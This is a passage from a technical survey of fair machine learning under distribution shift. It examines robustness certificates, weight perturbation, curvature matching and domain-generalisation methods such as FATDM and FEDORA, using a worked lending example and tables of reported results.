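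A search over infinitely many distributions for the largest fairness gap sounds impossible, but a duality theorem makes it manageable. For an average of some quantity $\psi$, the worst value in the set is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl\{\lambda\delta+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{source}}\Bigl[\max_{z'}\bigl(\psi(z')-\lambda\,c(z,z')\bigr)\Bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where $c(z,z')$ is the cost of moving a person from $z$ to $z'$ and $\lambda$ is the price of movement. Instead of a whole distribution, the auditor has to find only the most damaging affordable move for each person. For a fairness gap, this usually means moving people just across the decision boundary, so a classifier is fragile if many people are close to the boundary.

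The paper assigns an infinite cost to changing a person's group or label, because it treats both as reliable. Every target in the set therefore has the same share of applicants in each combination of group and label. This excludes the loan example's target at any radius, because group 1's repayers fall from 25% of all applicants in the source to 16% in the target. With savings as the only feature, the set contains no covariate shift that changes the share of high savers in either group.

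It does contain changes in the savings of people with a given outcome. Suppose the distance between high and low savings is 1. Moving 2.5% of all applicants, all of them repayers in group 1, from high to low savings reduces that group's true positive rate by $0.025/0.25=0.1$. The original rule therefore meets the limit of 0.1 only up to $\delta=0.025$. This certificate does not protect a lender against covariate shift.

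The paper gives evidence only for the part of the radius $\delta$ that accounts for sampling error. A sample differs from its population by chance, and the finite-sample results relate $\delta$ to the number of cases so that the worst gap within $\delta$ of the sample also covers the population. This matters because measured fairness gaps can vary widely even without a shift, as they did when a fixed model was tested on repeated samples of 1,000 people from standard data sets. For a real change of population, the paper assumes that the target lies within $\delta$, and a larger source sample can't show whether it does.

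### Perturbing the model's weights

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, don't describe possible targets directly. They begin with a bound on the parity gap, measured by average predictions:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{target}}\le\text{gap}_{\text{source}}+\Delta_0+\Delta_1.$$

Here $\Delta_a$ is the change in group $a$'s average prediction between source and target. They then argue that a shift in the data is equivalent to a change in the model's weights, in the sense that some altered model has the same average loss on the source as the original has on the target. Since they don't know the shift, they let an adversary change the weights by up to a distance $\rho$ and penalise the largest resulting rise in each group's average prediction.

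Finding the worst weight change exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method uses a first-order approximation, which needs two forward and two backward passes through the network for each update. The full objective is the sum of the classification loss, the source parity gap and this penalty, which favours models whose average predictions change little when their weights change slightly.

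The equivalence holds for average predictions, not for decisions. Suppose a logistic model predicts 0.8 for high savers and 0.2 for low savers. If the share of high savers in group 1 falls from 50% to 20%, the group's average prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.32. Lowering the model's intercept by about 1.1 would produce the same drop on the source data. But we can calculate that change only because we know the target, which we can't learn from the source data.

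A fixed radius can also make the penalty rank models wrongly. If a model's weight on savings is very large, its predictions are close to 0 or 1 and small changes in the weights hardly affect them, so the penalty is close to zero. But this model's average prediction for group 1 falls by 0.3 in the target, compared with 0.18 for the first model.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on real census data and on constructed shifts like those of Rezaei and colleagues. The table shows their results for predicting income from census data, with fairness measured between men and women. All figures are percentages.

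| Method | 2016 to 2018: accuracy | 2016 to 2018: parity gap | Michigan to California: accuracy | Michigan to California: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 77.8 | 3.3 | 75.6 | 5.2 |
| Parity penalty on the source | 77.7 | 2.1 | 75.5 | 2.9 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 75.9 | 2.4 | 73.4 | 1.0 |
| Weight perturbation | 77.5 | 1.4 | 74.6 | 1.4 |

Weight perturbation gave a good balance on both shifts, although adversarial debiasing had a smaller gap in California. The constructed shifts are less informative. On Adult, the parity-penalty model's gap was 3.8 points under the mildest shift and 3.7 under the strongest, so the shift was evidently not making models unfair. Weight perturbation had the smallest gap under the mildest shift, at 0.44 points. Under the strongest, it was more accurate than adversarial debiasing but had a larger gap, 1.75 points compared with 1.28. Jiang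 and colleagues explain that its advantage shrinks because the first-order approximation works only for mild shifts.

The radius $\rho$ is a setting of the training procedure, with no stated connection to how far one state or year differs from another.

### Matching the groups' sensitivity

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, also aim at unseen targets, but they don't specify an ambiguity set or prove a guarantee. They reason that two groups can have equal losses on the source while one group's loss is much more sensitive to change, so that group suffers more when the population shifts.

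Curvature matching measures sensitivity by curvature, which is how sharply a person's loss bends as the model's weights change. Calculating curvature exactly is slow, so the method approximates it by comparing the gradient at two nearby points. Training combines three terms: the classification loss, an adversarial term that hides group membership, and a penalty on the distance between the two groups' distributions of curvature. The paper's illustration shows the loss bending as a person's features change, although the definition concerns the model's weights. The two kinds of bending tend to be linked empirically, but no theorem establishes this.

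The method needs no target data. Wang and colleagues say so explicitly, and criticise Rezaei and colleagues' method for requiring it.

One test used US census data from before 1996 for training and measured the fairness gap between men and women in 2015. This gap is the sum of the differences in their false positive and false negative rates, in percentage points.

| Method | Gap, before 1996 | Gap, 2015 |
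|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5.9 | 10.2 |
| Curvature matching | 4.8 | 8.2 |

Curvature matching had the smallest gap in both periods, but both fair methods' gaps grew by about 72%, so most of its lead in 2015 came from starting with a smaller gap. The paper's first table gives 12.4 instead of 10.2 for adversarial debiasing in 2015, which would make curvature matching look more stable by comparison. Two decades of rising wages probably changed the chance that someone with a given job and education earns more than a fixed threshold, so this comparison doesn't test covariate shift alone.

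The evidence from photographs is better. Wang and colleagues trained models to predict gender from young celebrities' faces, with groups defined by whether the data set labels a person as chubby. Before any shift, the gap between the groups was about 31 points with both curvature matching and LAFTR, a competing fair method. On heavily compressed images, the gap was 33.1 with curvature matching and 37.5 with LAFTR. On older faces, it was 33.3 with curvature matching and 35.9 with LAFTR. The gap grew less with curvature matching, but the classifier remained very unfair.

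The method doesn't define a set of possible targets, so nobody has to choose the set's size, but a developer also can't tell which targets the method covers. The weight on the curvature penalty affects how strongly training matches the groups, and Wang and colleagues chose it by comparing results on noisy test data.

### Evidence for the size of the range

If the stated range is too narrow, the rule can exceed the fairness limit without any warning. Suppose the lender assumes that between 30% and 70% of group 1 are high savers and uses the best rule for that range, which accepts 80% of high savers and 20% of low savers. If the true share is 20%, the gap is 0.18, above the limit of 0.1. A wider range would have prevented this but lowered accuracy by 8 points.

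Even a small number of unlabelled applications can help the lender set the range. Suppose the true share is 40% and the lender sees 100 applications from group 1. If 40 of them come from high savers, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%, and the best rule for that range guarantees about 68% accuracy. With 1,000 applications and the same proportion, the interval runs from 37% to 43%. The lender can then accept only high savers, with 80% accuracy, and do as well as if it knew the true share. The guarantee is statistical, because one in 20 such intervals will miss the true share.

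If the lender can't obtain any applications from the new region, its experience elsewhere is the next best evidence. An expert's guess of 20% to 80% is easier to defend if the share has stayed between 30% and 60% in every region where the lender already operates. The lender can check its assumption against that record, although the record doesn't prove that the new region is similar.

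## Learning from several populations for one never seen

A lender that already operates in several regions can train on all their records at once and look for a rule whose fairness holds from one region to the next, in the hope that it will also hold in a region that has supplied no data. This approach is called domain generalisation. Pham and colleagues derive an upper bound on how unfair a classifier can become in the new population, and give conditions under which its fairness carries over exactly.

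### How unfair the new population can be

In Pham and colleagues' model, an encoder produces a representation $Z$ of the features $X$, and a classifier turns $Z$ into a score between 0 and 1. Their measure of unfairness, $U$, is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the good outcome, plus the same difference among people with the bad outcome. For a rule that only accepts or rejects, $U$ is the true positive rate gap plus the false positive rate gap. With $N$ source populations, the bound is

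$$\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{target}}\le{}&\frac1N\sum_i U_i+\sqrt2\,\min_i\sum_{y,a}d\bigl(P_{\text{target}}(X\mid y,a),\,P_i(X\mid y,a)\bigr)\\
&+\sqrt2\,\max_{i,j}\sum_{y,a}d\bigl(P_i(Z\mid y,a),\,P_j(Z\mid y,a)\bigr).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions. It is zero if they are identical and, with natural logarithms, at most about 0.83. The bound adds the average unfairness in the sources, the distance from the target to the nearest source, and the largest mismatch between any two sources after encoding.

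Among people with the same label and group, the average score can differ between two populations by at most $\sqrt2\,d$. The proof applies this bound between the target and the nearest source, then between that source and each of the others, and adds the bounds.

Suppose the lender has two regions, in which 50% and 30% of group 1 are high savers, and accepts only high savers. In group 0, the share is 50% everywhere. $U$ is 0 in the first region and 0.27 in the second, so the average is 0.14. For the new region, where 20% of group 1 are high savers, the distance to the nearest source adds 0.20. If the representation is savings itself, the mismatch between the sources adds 0.33. The bound is therefore 0.67, and the true value of $U$ in the new region is 0.44.

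Training can lower the source unfairness, because the developer has labels and groups for the sources. It can also lower the mismatch between sources, because the encoder determines $Z$. But it can't lower the distance to the target, which is computed on the raw features in the formula and so doesn't depend on the encoder. The developer also has no target data to measure it with. An encoder that discards savings would bring $U$ to zero in every region, yet the bound would still be 0.20. For a remote target the bound may rule out nothing, since $U$ can't exceed 2 and the target distance alone can reach 4.7.

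An earlier step of the proof uses the distance to the target after encoding, which is never larger than the distance before encoding and may be much smaller. Pham and colleagues tried to exploit this by limiting how strongly the encoder can magnify differences between inputs, but this took a lot of computation and didn't improve their results.

The mismatch between sources is in the bound only because the bound averages over them. The same proof, stopped at the nearest source, gives

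$$U_{\text{target}}\le\max_i U_i+\text{distance to the nearest source},$$

which is 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.48 in the example, much closer to the true 0.44. A developer who makes the classifier fair in every source therefore gets a guarantee of this kind without matching representations at all. The better argument for matching them is the result on exact transfer.

### When fairness carries over exactly

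Pham and colleagues prove that $U$ is the same in the target as in every source under two conditions:

- The target is a mixture of the sources, as if someone had pooled them in some proportion.
- Within each combination of label and group, $Z$ has the same distribution in every source.

A rule that is fair in every source population can still be unfair in a mixture of them. Suppose that half of each group are high savers in region P, and a fifth of each group are in region Q. The original rule has a true positive rate of 0.8 for both groups in P and 0.5 for both groups in Q, so it is fair in each region. Now let group 0 make up 80% of applicants in P and 20% in Q. In an even mixture of the two regions, most of group 0's repayers come from P and most of group 1's come from Q. The true positive rates are then 0.76 for group 0 and 0.58 for group 1, a gap of 0.17. If $Z$ had the same distribution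 among repayers in both regions, the rates in P and Q would be equal, and mixing the regions couldn't create a gap.

Accuracy carries over exactly under different conditions. Every source must have the same proportion of each label and the same distribution of $Z$ within each label.

The proof also has to show that a representation with the required property exists. Its example is pure noise, unrelated to label, group or population. A classifier that uses this noise is useless. Whether an informative representation exists depends on the kind of shift.

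### Why this invariance is not covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the chance of repaying given savings and group is the same across populations. Pham and colleagues instead need the distribution of the representation given repayment and group to stay the same, which means conditioning on the outcome rather than on savings.

Raw savings have this invariance when only the frequency of labels within a group changes. Suppose 32% of group 1 repay in the new region, down from 50%, but 80% of its repayers and 20% of its defaulters are still high savers. The original rule keeps its true positive rate of 0.8 and false positive rate of 0.2. But a high saver in group 1 now repays with probability 0.65 instead of 0.8, so the change isn't covariate shift.

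Under covariate shift, the loan example rules out every useful representation. Suppose the encoder outputs some value $z$ with probability $u$ for a high saver and $v$ for a low saver. High savers make up 80% of group 1's repayers in the region with a 50% share, and 63% in the region with a 30% share. For $z$ to be equally common among repayers in both regions,

$$0.80\,u+0.20\,v=0.63\,u+0.37\,v,$$

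which is true only if $u=v$. The same goes for every other value that the encoder can output, so $Z$ carries no information about savings. Without savings, the lender's most accurate option in the new region is to reject everyone, which is perfectly fair and correct for 59% of applicants. The original rule is correct for 80%.

An encoder that also takes the group as input could keep the savings feature for group 0, whose savings don't shift. The lender could then accept group 0's high savers and a random 80% of group 1. This satisfies equal opportunity in every region, but it allocates group 1's loans by lottery, and its accuracy in the new region is about 60%.

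An informative match is easier to find with richer features. With four levels of savings and two regions, matching group 1's repayers and its defaulters across the regions imposes only two equations, and some informative combination of levels will usually satisfy both. That combination may not match in a third region unless the region is a mixture of the first two.

The invariance is easier to achieve when a shift changes the form of the features but not their content. If one hospital's X-rays are rotated by 15 degrees, every image has an exact counterpart at the other hospital, and an encoder can ignore the angle without losing any sign of disease. In the loan example, the feature that shifts is the one that predicts repayment, so an encoder that ignored it would lose information about repayment.

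### FATDM: translate, then match

The usual way to match representations is to train opponents that try to tell the sources apart. Here that would take one opponent for each label and another for each combination of label and group, which is six for two labels and two groups, and training becomes unstable as the number grows. Pham and colleagues instead use a method they call Fairness and Accuracy Transfer by Density Matching, or FATDM:

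1. Train two image translators on the source data. Each takes an image from one source and alters it to look as if it came from another. One translator learns from batches of images that share a label, the other from batches that share both label and group.
2. Pass each training image through both translators to get two altered copies.
3. Train the encoder and classifier on a sum of three losses: the classification loss, the unfairness in the sources multiplied by $\omega$, and the squared distance between the representation of each image and those of its copies, multiplied by $\gamma$.

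The translators come from existing image-generation systems, StarGAN or CycleGAN, and either worked about equally well.

Pham and colleagues prove that pulling together the representations of an image and its translated copies also matches the distributions, provided that the translators are invertible and reproduce the other source's distribution exactly. No such translator exists when savings is the only feature, because an invertible translator can only keep the two savings levels or swap them, and neither turns a population with 63% high savers into one with 80%. A randomised translator would have to turn nearly half of the low-saving repayers into high savers, and the matching loss would then push the representations of low and high savers together.

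A method that matches the overall distribution of $Z$, ignoring labels, faces the conflict described earlier for groups with different repayment rates. If half of a group repay in one population and 32% in another, a classifier that accepts the same share in both has error rates in the two populations that add up to at least 18 percentage points. Pham and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind and use it to argue for matching within labels.

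They tested FATDM on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. In one task, the model detects an enlarged heart, the groups are men and women, and the populations are four age bands: 18 to 39, 40 to 59, 60 to 79, and 80 to 99. In the other, the model detects fluid in the lungs, the groups are the age bands, and the populations are images rotated by 0 to 60 degrees. For each task, they trained on all the populations but one and tested on the one left out.

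Every competing method also had a fairness penalty on the sources, but the resulting fairness largely failed to carry over to the left-out population. For each method, the researchers raised $\omega$ from 0 to 10 and plotted error against unfairness in that population. A smaller area under the curve means a better trade-off. With error measured by the misclassification rate and fairness by equalised odds, the area for the enlarged-heart task was 0.24 for FATDM and 0.49 for the next best method. For fluid in the lungs, the areas were 0.07 and 0.33.

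Pham and colleagues report that FATDM had the smallest area throughout, but their tables show two exceptions among 40 comparisons, both for equal opportunity in the enlarged-heart task. In one, plain training on the pooled sources had a smaller area than FATDM (0.21 against 0.27). They also rescaled error and unfairness to run from 0 to 1 before calculating the areas, so the areas rank the methods but don't show how large the gaps between them were.

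### FEDORA: generate new training populations

A developer can create additional sources instead of matching the existing ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduce a method for this, called FEDORA, in *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously*. Dependence shift is their term for a change in the relation between group and label, as when most men in one set of kitchen photographs are cooking and most men in another are not. They assume that $P(Y\mid X,A)$ stays the same, as in the strict form of covariate shift. The loan example contains both covariate and dependence shift, because the fall in group 1's savings also lowers its repayment rate.

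FEDORA assumes that every case combines three hidden factors. A semantic factor determines the label, a sensitive factor encodes group membership, and a style factor is specific to the population. Training has three steps.

1. Train three encoders to extract the factors and a decoder to rebuild the case from them. The losses require that the rebuilt case resemble the original, that factors survive a round trip through decoder and encoder, and that a small classifier can read the group from the sensitive factor.
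2. For each training case, keep the semantic factor and the label, and draw a new sensitive factor and a new style factor at random. The decoder turns these into a synthetic case, and the small classifier assigns its group.
3. Train the main classifier on the original labels, with one penalty for predictions that differ between a case and its synthetic copy and another for demographic parity gaps in the originals and the copies. The weight of each penalty rises while its limit is exceeded and falls otherwise.

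In the demonstration with handwritten digits, the digit is the semantic factor, its colour is the style and the background colour is the group. The synthetic images keep the digit and change both colours.

The synthetic populations vary less than Zhao and colleagues suggest when they call the relations between group and label arbitrary. The algorithm draws the sensitive factor independently for every case, so apart from chance, group and label are unrelated in the synthetic data. Training on these data teaches the classifier to ignore visible signs of group membership, but it doesn't prepare the classifier for a region where one group has less in savings, because the semantic factor has the same distribution in both synthetic groups. If savings is the semantic factor, the original loan rule treats every case and its copy alike and has no parity gap in the synthetic data. If the lender trained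 in the original source region, where the rule has no gap either, FEDORA would not change the rule, and the gap of 0.3 in the new region would remain.

Zhao and colleagues also bound the parity gap in an unseen target using the same three quantities, and they too note that training can't control the distance to the target. But their bound measures the distances between sources on the original data rather than on a learned representation, so training can't reduce those either and can only reduce the sources' own parity gaps.

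In one experiment, the model predicts from a photograph whether a person is at least 50. The groups are men and women, and the populations are seven racial categories. The table gives a parity score for three of the left-out populations. A score of 1 means that men and women get positive predictions at the same rate.

| Left-out population | Pooled training | FATDM | FEDORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
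| White | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Latino | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of all seven | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

FEDORA was also slightly more accurate on average, at 93.4% compared with 92.5% for FATDM and 93.1% for pooled training. Its lead over FATDM is small compared with the spread between repeated runs, which was 0.17 for the White population. The choice of left-out population matters far more, with FEDORA scoring 0.94 on one and 0.52 on another.

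In *Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) address the same two shifts with only two hidden factors, content and style. They sort each group's content factors into clusters and rebuild every case from the cluster averages. A penalty requires the two groups to fall into corresponding clusters at the same rates, which is demographic parity applied to the representation.

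### Removing information about group and population

Lian, Hu and colleagues, in *Fair Domain Generalization* (2026), restate the problem in terms of mutual information. The mutual information $I(V;W\mid T)$ is the amount that knowing $V$ reveals about $W$ once $T$ is known, and it is zero if there is nothing to learn. Let $D$ be the source that a case comes from, $K$ the number of combinations of label and group, and $p_{\min}$ the share of the rarest combination. Their bound on the equalised odds gap in the target is

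$$\frac{\sqrt{2I(A;\hat Y\mid Y,D)}+\sqrt{2I(D;\hat Y\mid Y,A)}}{K\,p_{\min}}+\frac2K\sum_{y,a}\delta\bigl(P_{\text{target}}(X\mid y,a),\,\bar P(X\mid y,a)\bigr).$$

$I(A;\hat Y\mid Y,D)$ measures how much predictions reveal about the group among people with the same label in the same source, and it is zero if the classifier satisfies equalised odds in every source. $I(D;\hat Y\mid Y,A)$ measures how much predictions reveal about the source among people with the same label and group. The sum contains total variation distances $\delta$ from the target to $\bar P$, the average of the sources. As in the earlier bounds, these distances depend on the unseen target, and training can't change them.

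This bound holds for any number of labels and groups, whereas Pham and colleagues prove theirs for two of each. It also compares whole distributions of predictions, not just average scores. But it is loose when some combination of label and group is rare. With two labels and two groups, if the rarest combination has a probability of 5%, the denominator is 0.2, so a mutual information of only 0.01 adds 0.71 to the bound.

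Mutual information is hard to estimate for representations with hundreds of dimensions, so Lian and colleagues' two-stage method penalises distance correlation instead. Like mutual information, distance correlation is zero only when the two representations are independent. They calculate it by comparing the distances between every pair of cases in both representations. The correlation is high if pairs that are far apart in one also tend to be far apart in the other.

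1. Train one encoder to recognise the source and another to recognise the group, then freeze both.
2. Train the main encoder and the classifier on the classification loss plus two penalties. One is the distance correlation between the main representation and the group encoder's output, among cases with the same label and source. The other is the distance correlation with the source encoder's output, among cases with the same label.

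A setting $\lambda$ moves weight from the classification loss to the group penalty. The network takes $\lambda$ as an input, so a developer can train once and choose the trade-off afterwards.

The penalties again suit some shifts better than others. In the loan example, predictions can't depend on savings if they are independent of region among people who repay.

Lian and colleagues used photographs of celebrities (CelebA), photographs of facial expressions (AffectNet) and online comments (Jigsaw). In AffectNet, the groups are perceived races and the populations are perceived ages. In the main test, models are trained on people who look 30 or older and tested on children under 10. The table gives averages over three runs, with accuracy in per cent and equalised odds gaps in percentage points.

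| Method | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: gap | AffectNet: accuracy | AffectNet: gap | Jigsaw: accuracy | Jigsaw: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 82.8 | 14.2 | 62.8 | 15.0 | 82.4 | 17.8 |
| Source penalty only | 89.6 | 13.5 | 69.8 | 15.2 | 87.4 | 18.8 |
| Group penalty only | 79.4 | 13.8 | 59.4 | 14.8 | 81.4 | 15.5 |
| FEDORA | 85.7 | 10.6 | 65.8 | 10.2 | 84.4 | 12.6 |
| FATDM | 85.4 | 10.9 | 65.6 | 9.8 | 85.7 | 12.3 |
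| Both penalties, plain labels | 84.3 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 12.4 |
| Both penalties, full method | 88.7 | 8.2 | 68.9 | 8.4 | 86.3 | 9.7 |

Plain domain-invariant training, which uses only the source penalty, gives the best accuracy but hardly changes the gap, and slightly widens it on two of the data sets. The group penalty alone barely reduces the gap on the two photograph data sets. Using both penalties cuts the CelebA gap from 14.2 to 8.2 points, with accuracy 0.9 points lower than with the source penalty alone. This supports the idea behind all three bounds, that fairness in the sources and similarity between them both matter.

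The version with plain labels calculates the correlations directly from the source and group labels, without the two extra encoders. It is closest to the theory, and it did about as well as FEDORA and FATDM, or slightly worse. Most of the advantage over these two methods therefore comes from the encoders, which aren't part of the bound. Lian and colleagues suggest that encoders help because a label alone doesn't show how similar two members of a group are.

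The choice of dependence measure also mattered. On CelebA, the gap was 8.4 with HSIC and 13.8 with a neural estimate of mutual information. HSIC requires choosing a kernel function, whereas distance correlation does not. The neural estimator approximates a lower bound on mutual information, and reducing a lower bound does not necessarily reduce the mutual information itself.

### Other guarantees for unseen populations

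FAIRM, Li and Zhang's method for selecting stable features without a causal graph, uses a different standard of fairness, multi-calibration. This requires that, in every population, the average outcome among people with a given score equal that score. Under covariate shift, the true repayment probabilities meet this requirement everywhere. Like predictive parity, multi-calibration holds in the loan example's new region even though the true positive rates are unequal.

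FAIRM would nevertheless drop savings, because it requires the average square of a feature to be the same in all sources. With high savings coded as 1 and low savings as 0, that average is the share of high savers. Li and Zhang show that methods with a weaker condition, which requires only the average outcome given the features to be the same across sources, are also multi-calibrated. FAIRM uses the stricter condition to lower the worst-case prediction error.

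Their guarantee requires the training populations to be diverse enough that any feature that varies across possible populations also varies among them. If half of group 1 were high savers in every region where the lender operates, savings would look stable, and FAIRM would keep it as a feature even though it shifts in the next region. Li and Zhang tested the method on synthetic data and handwritten digits.

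*Rural Readiness* assumes no link between the sources and the target, so it can't guarantee a low error. Instead, it requires the learner to do nearly as well on the target as the worst rule that fits all the sources. This guarantee is strong when the sources are informative, because all such rules then do well, but it means almost nothing when the sources are identical to each other and unlike the target. The paper is motivated by a form of fairness, which is that rural patients should benefit from models that rich hospitals developed. But its guarantees cover error within a population, not gaps between groups, and two rules that fit the sources equally well can have very different gaps in a new region.

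### Whether Pham and colleagues were first

Pham and colleagues describe their work as the first on domain generalisation with fairness in mind, but their claim that all earlier research on fairness under shift dealt with domain adaptation is too broad. In 2020, Mandal and colleagues trained fair classifiers from a single source without target data, and Singh and colleagues' feature selection doesn't need target data either.

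Zhao and colleagues' overview of the field lists two earlier methods that also learn from several sources and need no access to the target, *Causal modeling for fairness in dynamical systems* (2020) and *Environment inference for invariant learning* (2021). Li and colleagues also treat the second as fairness-aware domain generalisation, but note that it handles only changes in the relation between group and label.

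Lian and colleagues make a narrower claim that still holds, crediting Pham and colleagues with the first method for this setting that gives upper bounds on both error and unfairness in the unseen population. The earlier single-source methods protect against a stated set of targets, and none uses differences between observed populations to learn what may vary.

### What a left-out population can show

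In each of these experiments, researchers split a single data set and hid one part from the model. The hidden part need not be a mixture of the others, so the tests go beyond the conditions for exact transfer. For example, children's faces differ substantially from those of adults over 30. But the hidden part still has much in common with the rest. In the X-ray tests, all the images come from one hospital and diagnoses were recorded in the same way. A new hospital may differ in both its images and how it records diagnoses, and Yang and colleagues found that models that were fair on X-rays from Boston were often unfair elsewhere.

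Accuracy can fall sharply even within one data set. Zhao and colleagues trained models to tell indoor from outdoor photographs, leaving out one period at a time for testing. FEDORA classified about 93% of photographs correctly when the omitted period was 2000 to 2009 or 2010 to 2014, but only 63% when it was before 1999. No other method in their main comparison did better on the oldest photographs.

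The published results also somewhat overstate how well these methods would work in practice. Lian and colleagues ran each trade-off method at many settings and reported the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness in the left-out population. A lender with no outcomes from the new region couldn't choose settings this way. Each of the three methods also came first in the paper that introduced it. In Lian and colleagues' tests, FEDORA and FATDM were nearly tied.

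Training on more source populations doesn't reliably help. On AffectNet, the gap Lian and colleagues reported fell from 8.8 points with two source populations to 8.4 with three and 8.1 with five, but the reported spreads, between 0.5 and 1.1 points, are as large as the differences. They created the extra populations by dividing the same age range more finely, so the model had more labels for the sources but no new kinds of people. Pham and colleagues varied the number of rotation angles while keeping the amount of training data fixed, and found the best trade-off with two sources and the worst with three. They suspect that another source may bring the target closer to the sources but make it harder for the model to be accurate, fair and invariant across all of them.

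A lender can run the same kind of test on its own regions. Suppose 50%, 40% and 30% of group 1 are high savers in the three regions where it operates. If it trains on two regions at a time and gets the original rule each time, the true positive rate gaps in the left-out regions are 0, 0.07 and 0.17. These gaps clearly show that the rule's fairness depends on savings in group 1, but the gap in the new region will be larger, at 0.3.

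Three results give limited assurance, even if the new region is no more unusual than the existing ones. Each of the four regions is then equally likely to have the largest gap, so there is roughly a one in four chance that the new region's gap will be larger than any the lender has seen. With 19 existing regions, the chance falls to one in 20.

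## When the relation between features and labels also changes

A lender can check whether people with the same savings repay at the same rate in each of its existing regions. It can't check this in a region where nobody has yet repaid or defaulted, and the methods for covariate shift assume that the rate is the same there too. If the rate differs, a fair rule can become unfair, or vice versa, even if the mix of applicants stays the same.

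### Two regions with identical applications

Suppose the lender opens in two new regions, East and West. In both, half of each group are high savers, as in the source, and the lender still accepts only high savers. In East, high and low savers in each group also repay at the same rates as in the source. In West, savings no longer predict repayment in group 1, so its high and low savers both repay with probability 0.5.

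| | East, both groups | West, group 0 | West, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of high savers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share who would repay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The rule satisfies equalised odds in East, but in West its true and false positive rates each differ by 0.3 between groups. Applications have the same distribution in both regions, so any test that uses only applications is equally likely to raise an alarm in either region.

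*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) demonstrates this with a detector for tabular foundation models. Swapping the labels while leaving the features unchanged lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of ten data sets the detector's score (AUROC) stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. Changes in label frequency hardly affected accuracy, but they triggered the detector whenever they altered the features. Such a detector is therefore a poor guide to whether a model still works.

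A lender can still calculate how much repayment behaviour would have to change to matter. In the original loan example, where 20% of group 1 are high savers in the target population, the gap in true positive rates is 0.3 if repayment behaviour hasn't changed. If every repayment probability may have moved by up to 0.05 in either direction, the gap lies between 0.16 and 0.42. Group 1 certainly has the lower rate as long as no probability has moved by more than about 0.10. The lender can't learn from the applications whether larger changes are likely, but it may be able to learn this from its records in other regions.

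### Why people with the same features behave differently

The most common cause is probably a feature that nobody recorded. Suppose that three quarters of high savers have steady jobs and repay with probability 0.9, while the rest repay with probability 0.5. Overall, high savers repay with probability 0.8. In a region where only a quarter of high savers have steady jobs, that probability is 0.6, even though people with the same savings and job type repay at the same rates in both places. If the lender had recorded who has a steady job, the difference between the regions would be covariate shift.

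Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), found a case of this in US census data. A model that predicts whether someone earns more than \$50,000 lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico. The features didn't include how well a person speaks English, which is distributed very differently in the two places and probably affects earnings differently too. Adding this feature reduced the loss to about 2 points. It did not significantly change the loss between California and South Dakota, so a developer has to know something about the particular target to guess what is missing.

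Labels can also change because people record them differently. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards, so the correct label for the same image changes. A change in how a clinic measures a feature, as with the self-reported fevers in the flu example, has a similar effect.

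In lending, the source labels may be misleading because the lender only sees whether the people it approved repaid. Suppose that loan officers approved a quarter of group 1's low savers, choosing those who made a good impression in person. Half of those approved repaid, while the rejected low savers would have repaid with probability 0.1. The recorded repayment rate for group 1's low savers is then 0.5, but the rate for all of them is $0.25\times0.5+0.75\times0.1=0.2$. If the lender applied the recorded rate to the loan example's target population, it would estimate group 1's true positive rate as $0.16/(0.16+0.40)$, or 0.29, when it is really 0.5.

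*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) used public data to match US mortgage applications, which record applicants' demographics, with repayment records from the mortgage company Freddie Mac. The matched data also lack repayment outcomes for people whose applications lenders turned down.

### Which fairness measures survive which change

The damage to a fixed rule depends on which part of the distribution changes. In the table, "survives" means the gap between groups is the same in the target as in the source.

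| What changes | What stays fixed | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group proportions | $P(X,Y\mid A)$ | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Label frequency within groups | $P(X\mid Y,A)$ | Can fail | Survives | Can fail |
| Features (covariate shift) | $P(Y\mid X,A)$ | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Label relation alone | $P(X,A)$ | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |

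Equal opportunity behaves like equalised odds in each case. When only the relation between features and labels changes, a rule that satisfied demographic parity still satisfies it, because the rule is applied to people with the same features and makes the same decisions.

In general, no group fairness criterion is guaranteed to hold under covariate shift. The loan example kept predictive parity only because everyone the rule accepts has the same chance of repaying. A rule that accepts applicants with different chances of repaying can violate predictive parity when the mix of accepted applicants changes in one group.

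Asiaee and Aryan work out what happens when label frequency changes within groups, a shift they call group-conditional prior probability shift. As in the earlier example of such a shift, a fixed rule keeps both its error rates. But the acceptance rate of group $a$ mixes them in proportion to $\pi_a$, the share of the group with the good outcome:

$$\text{acceptance}_a=\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a+(1-\pi_a)\,\text{FPR}_a.$$

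With true and false positive rates of 0.8 and 0.2, a fall in $\pi_a$ from 50% to 30% lowers the acceptance rate from 50% to $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=38\%$. If nothing changes in the other group, this creates a parity gap of 12 points. The rule also violates predictive parity, because $0.24/0.38$, or 63%, of the people it accepts in the affected group now repay, compared with 80% in the other group.

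Parity can survive such a shift if the two groups' changes happen to cancel. For a rule that was at parity before, this requires

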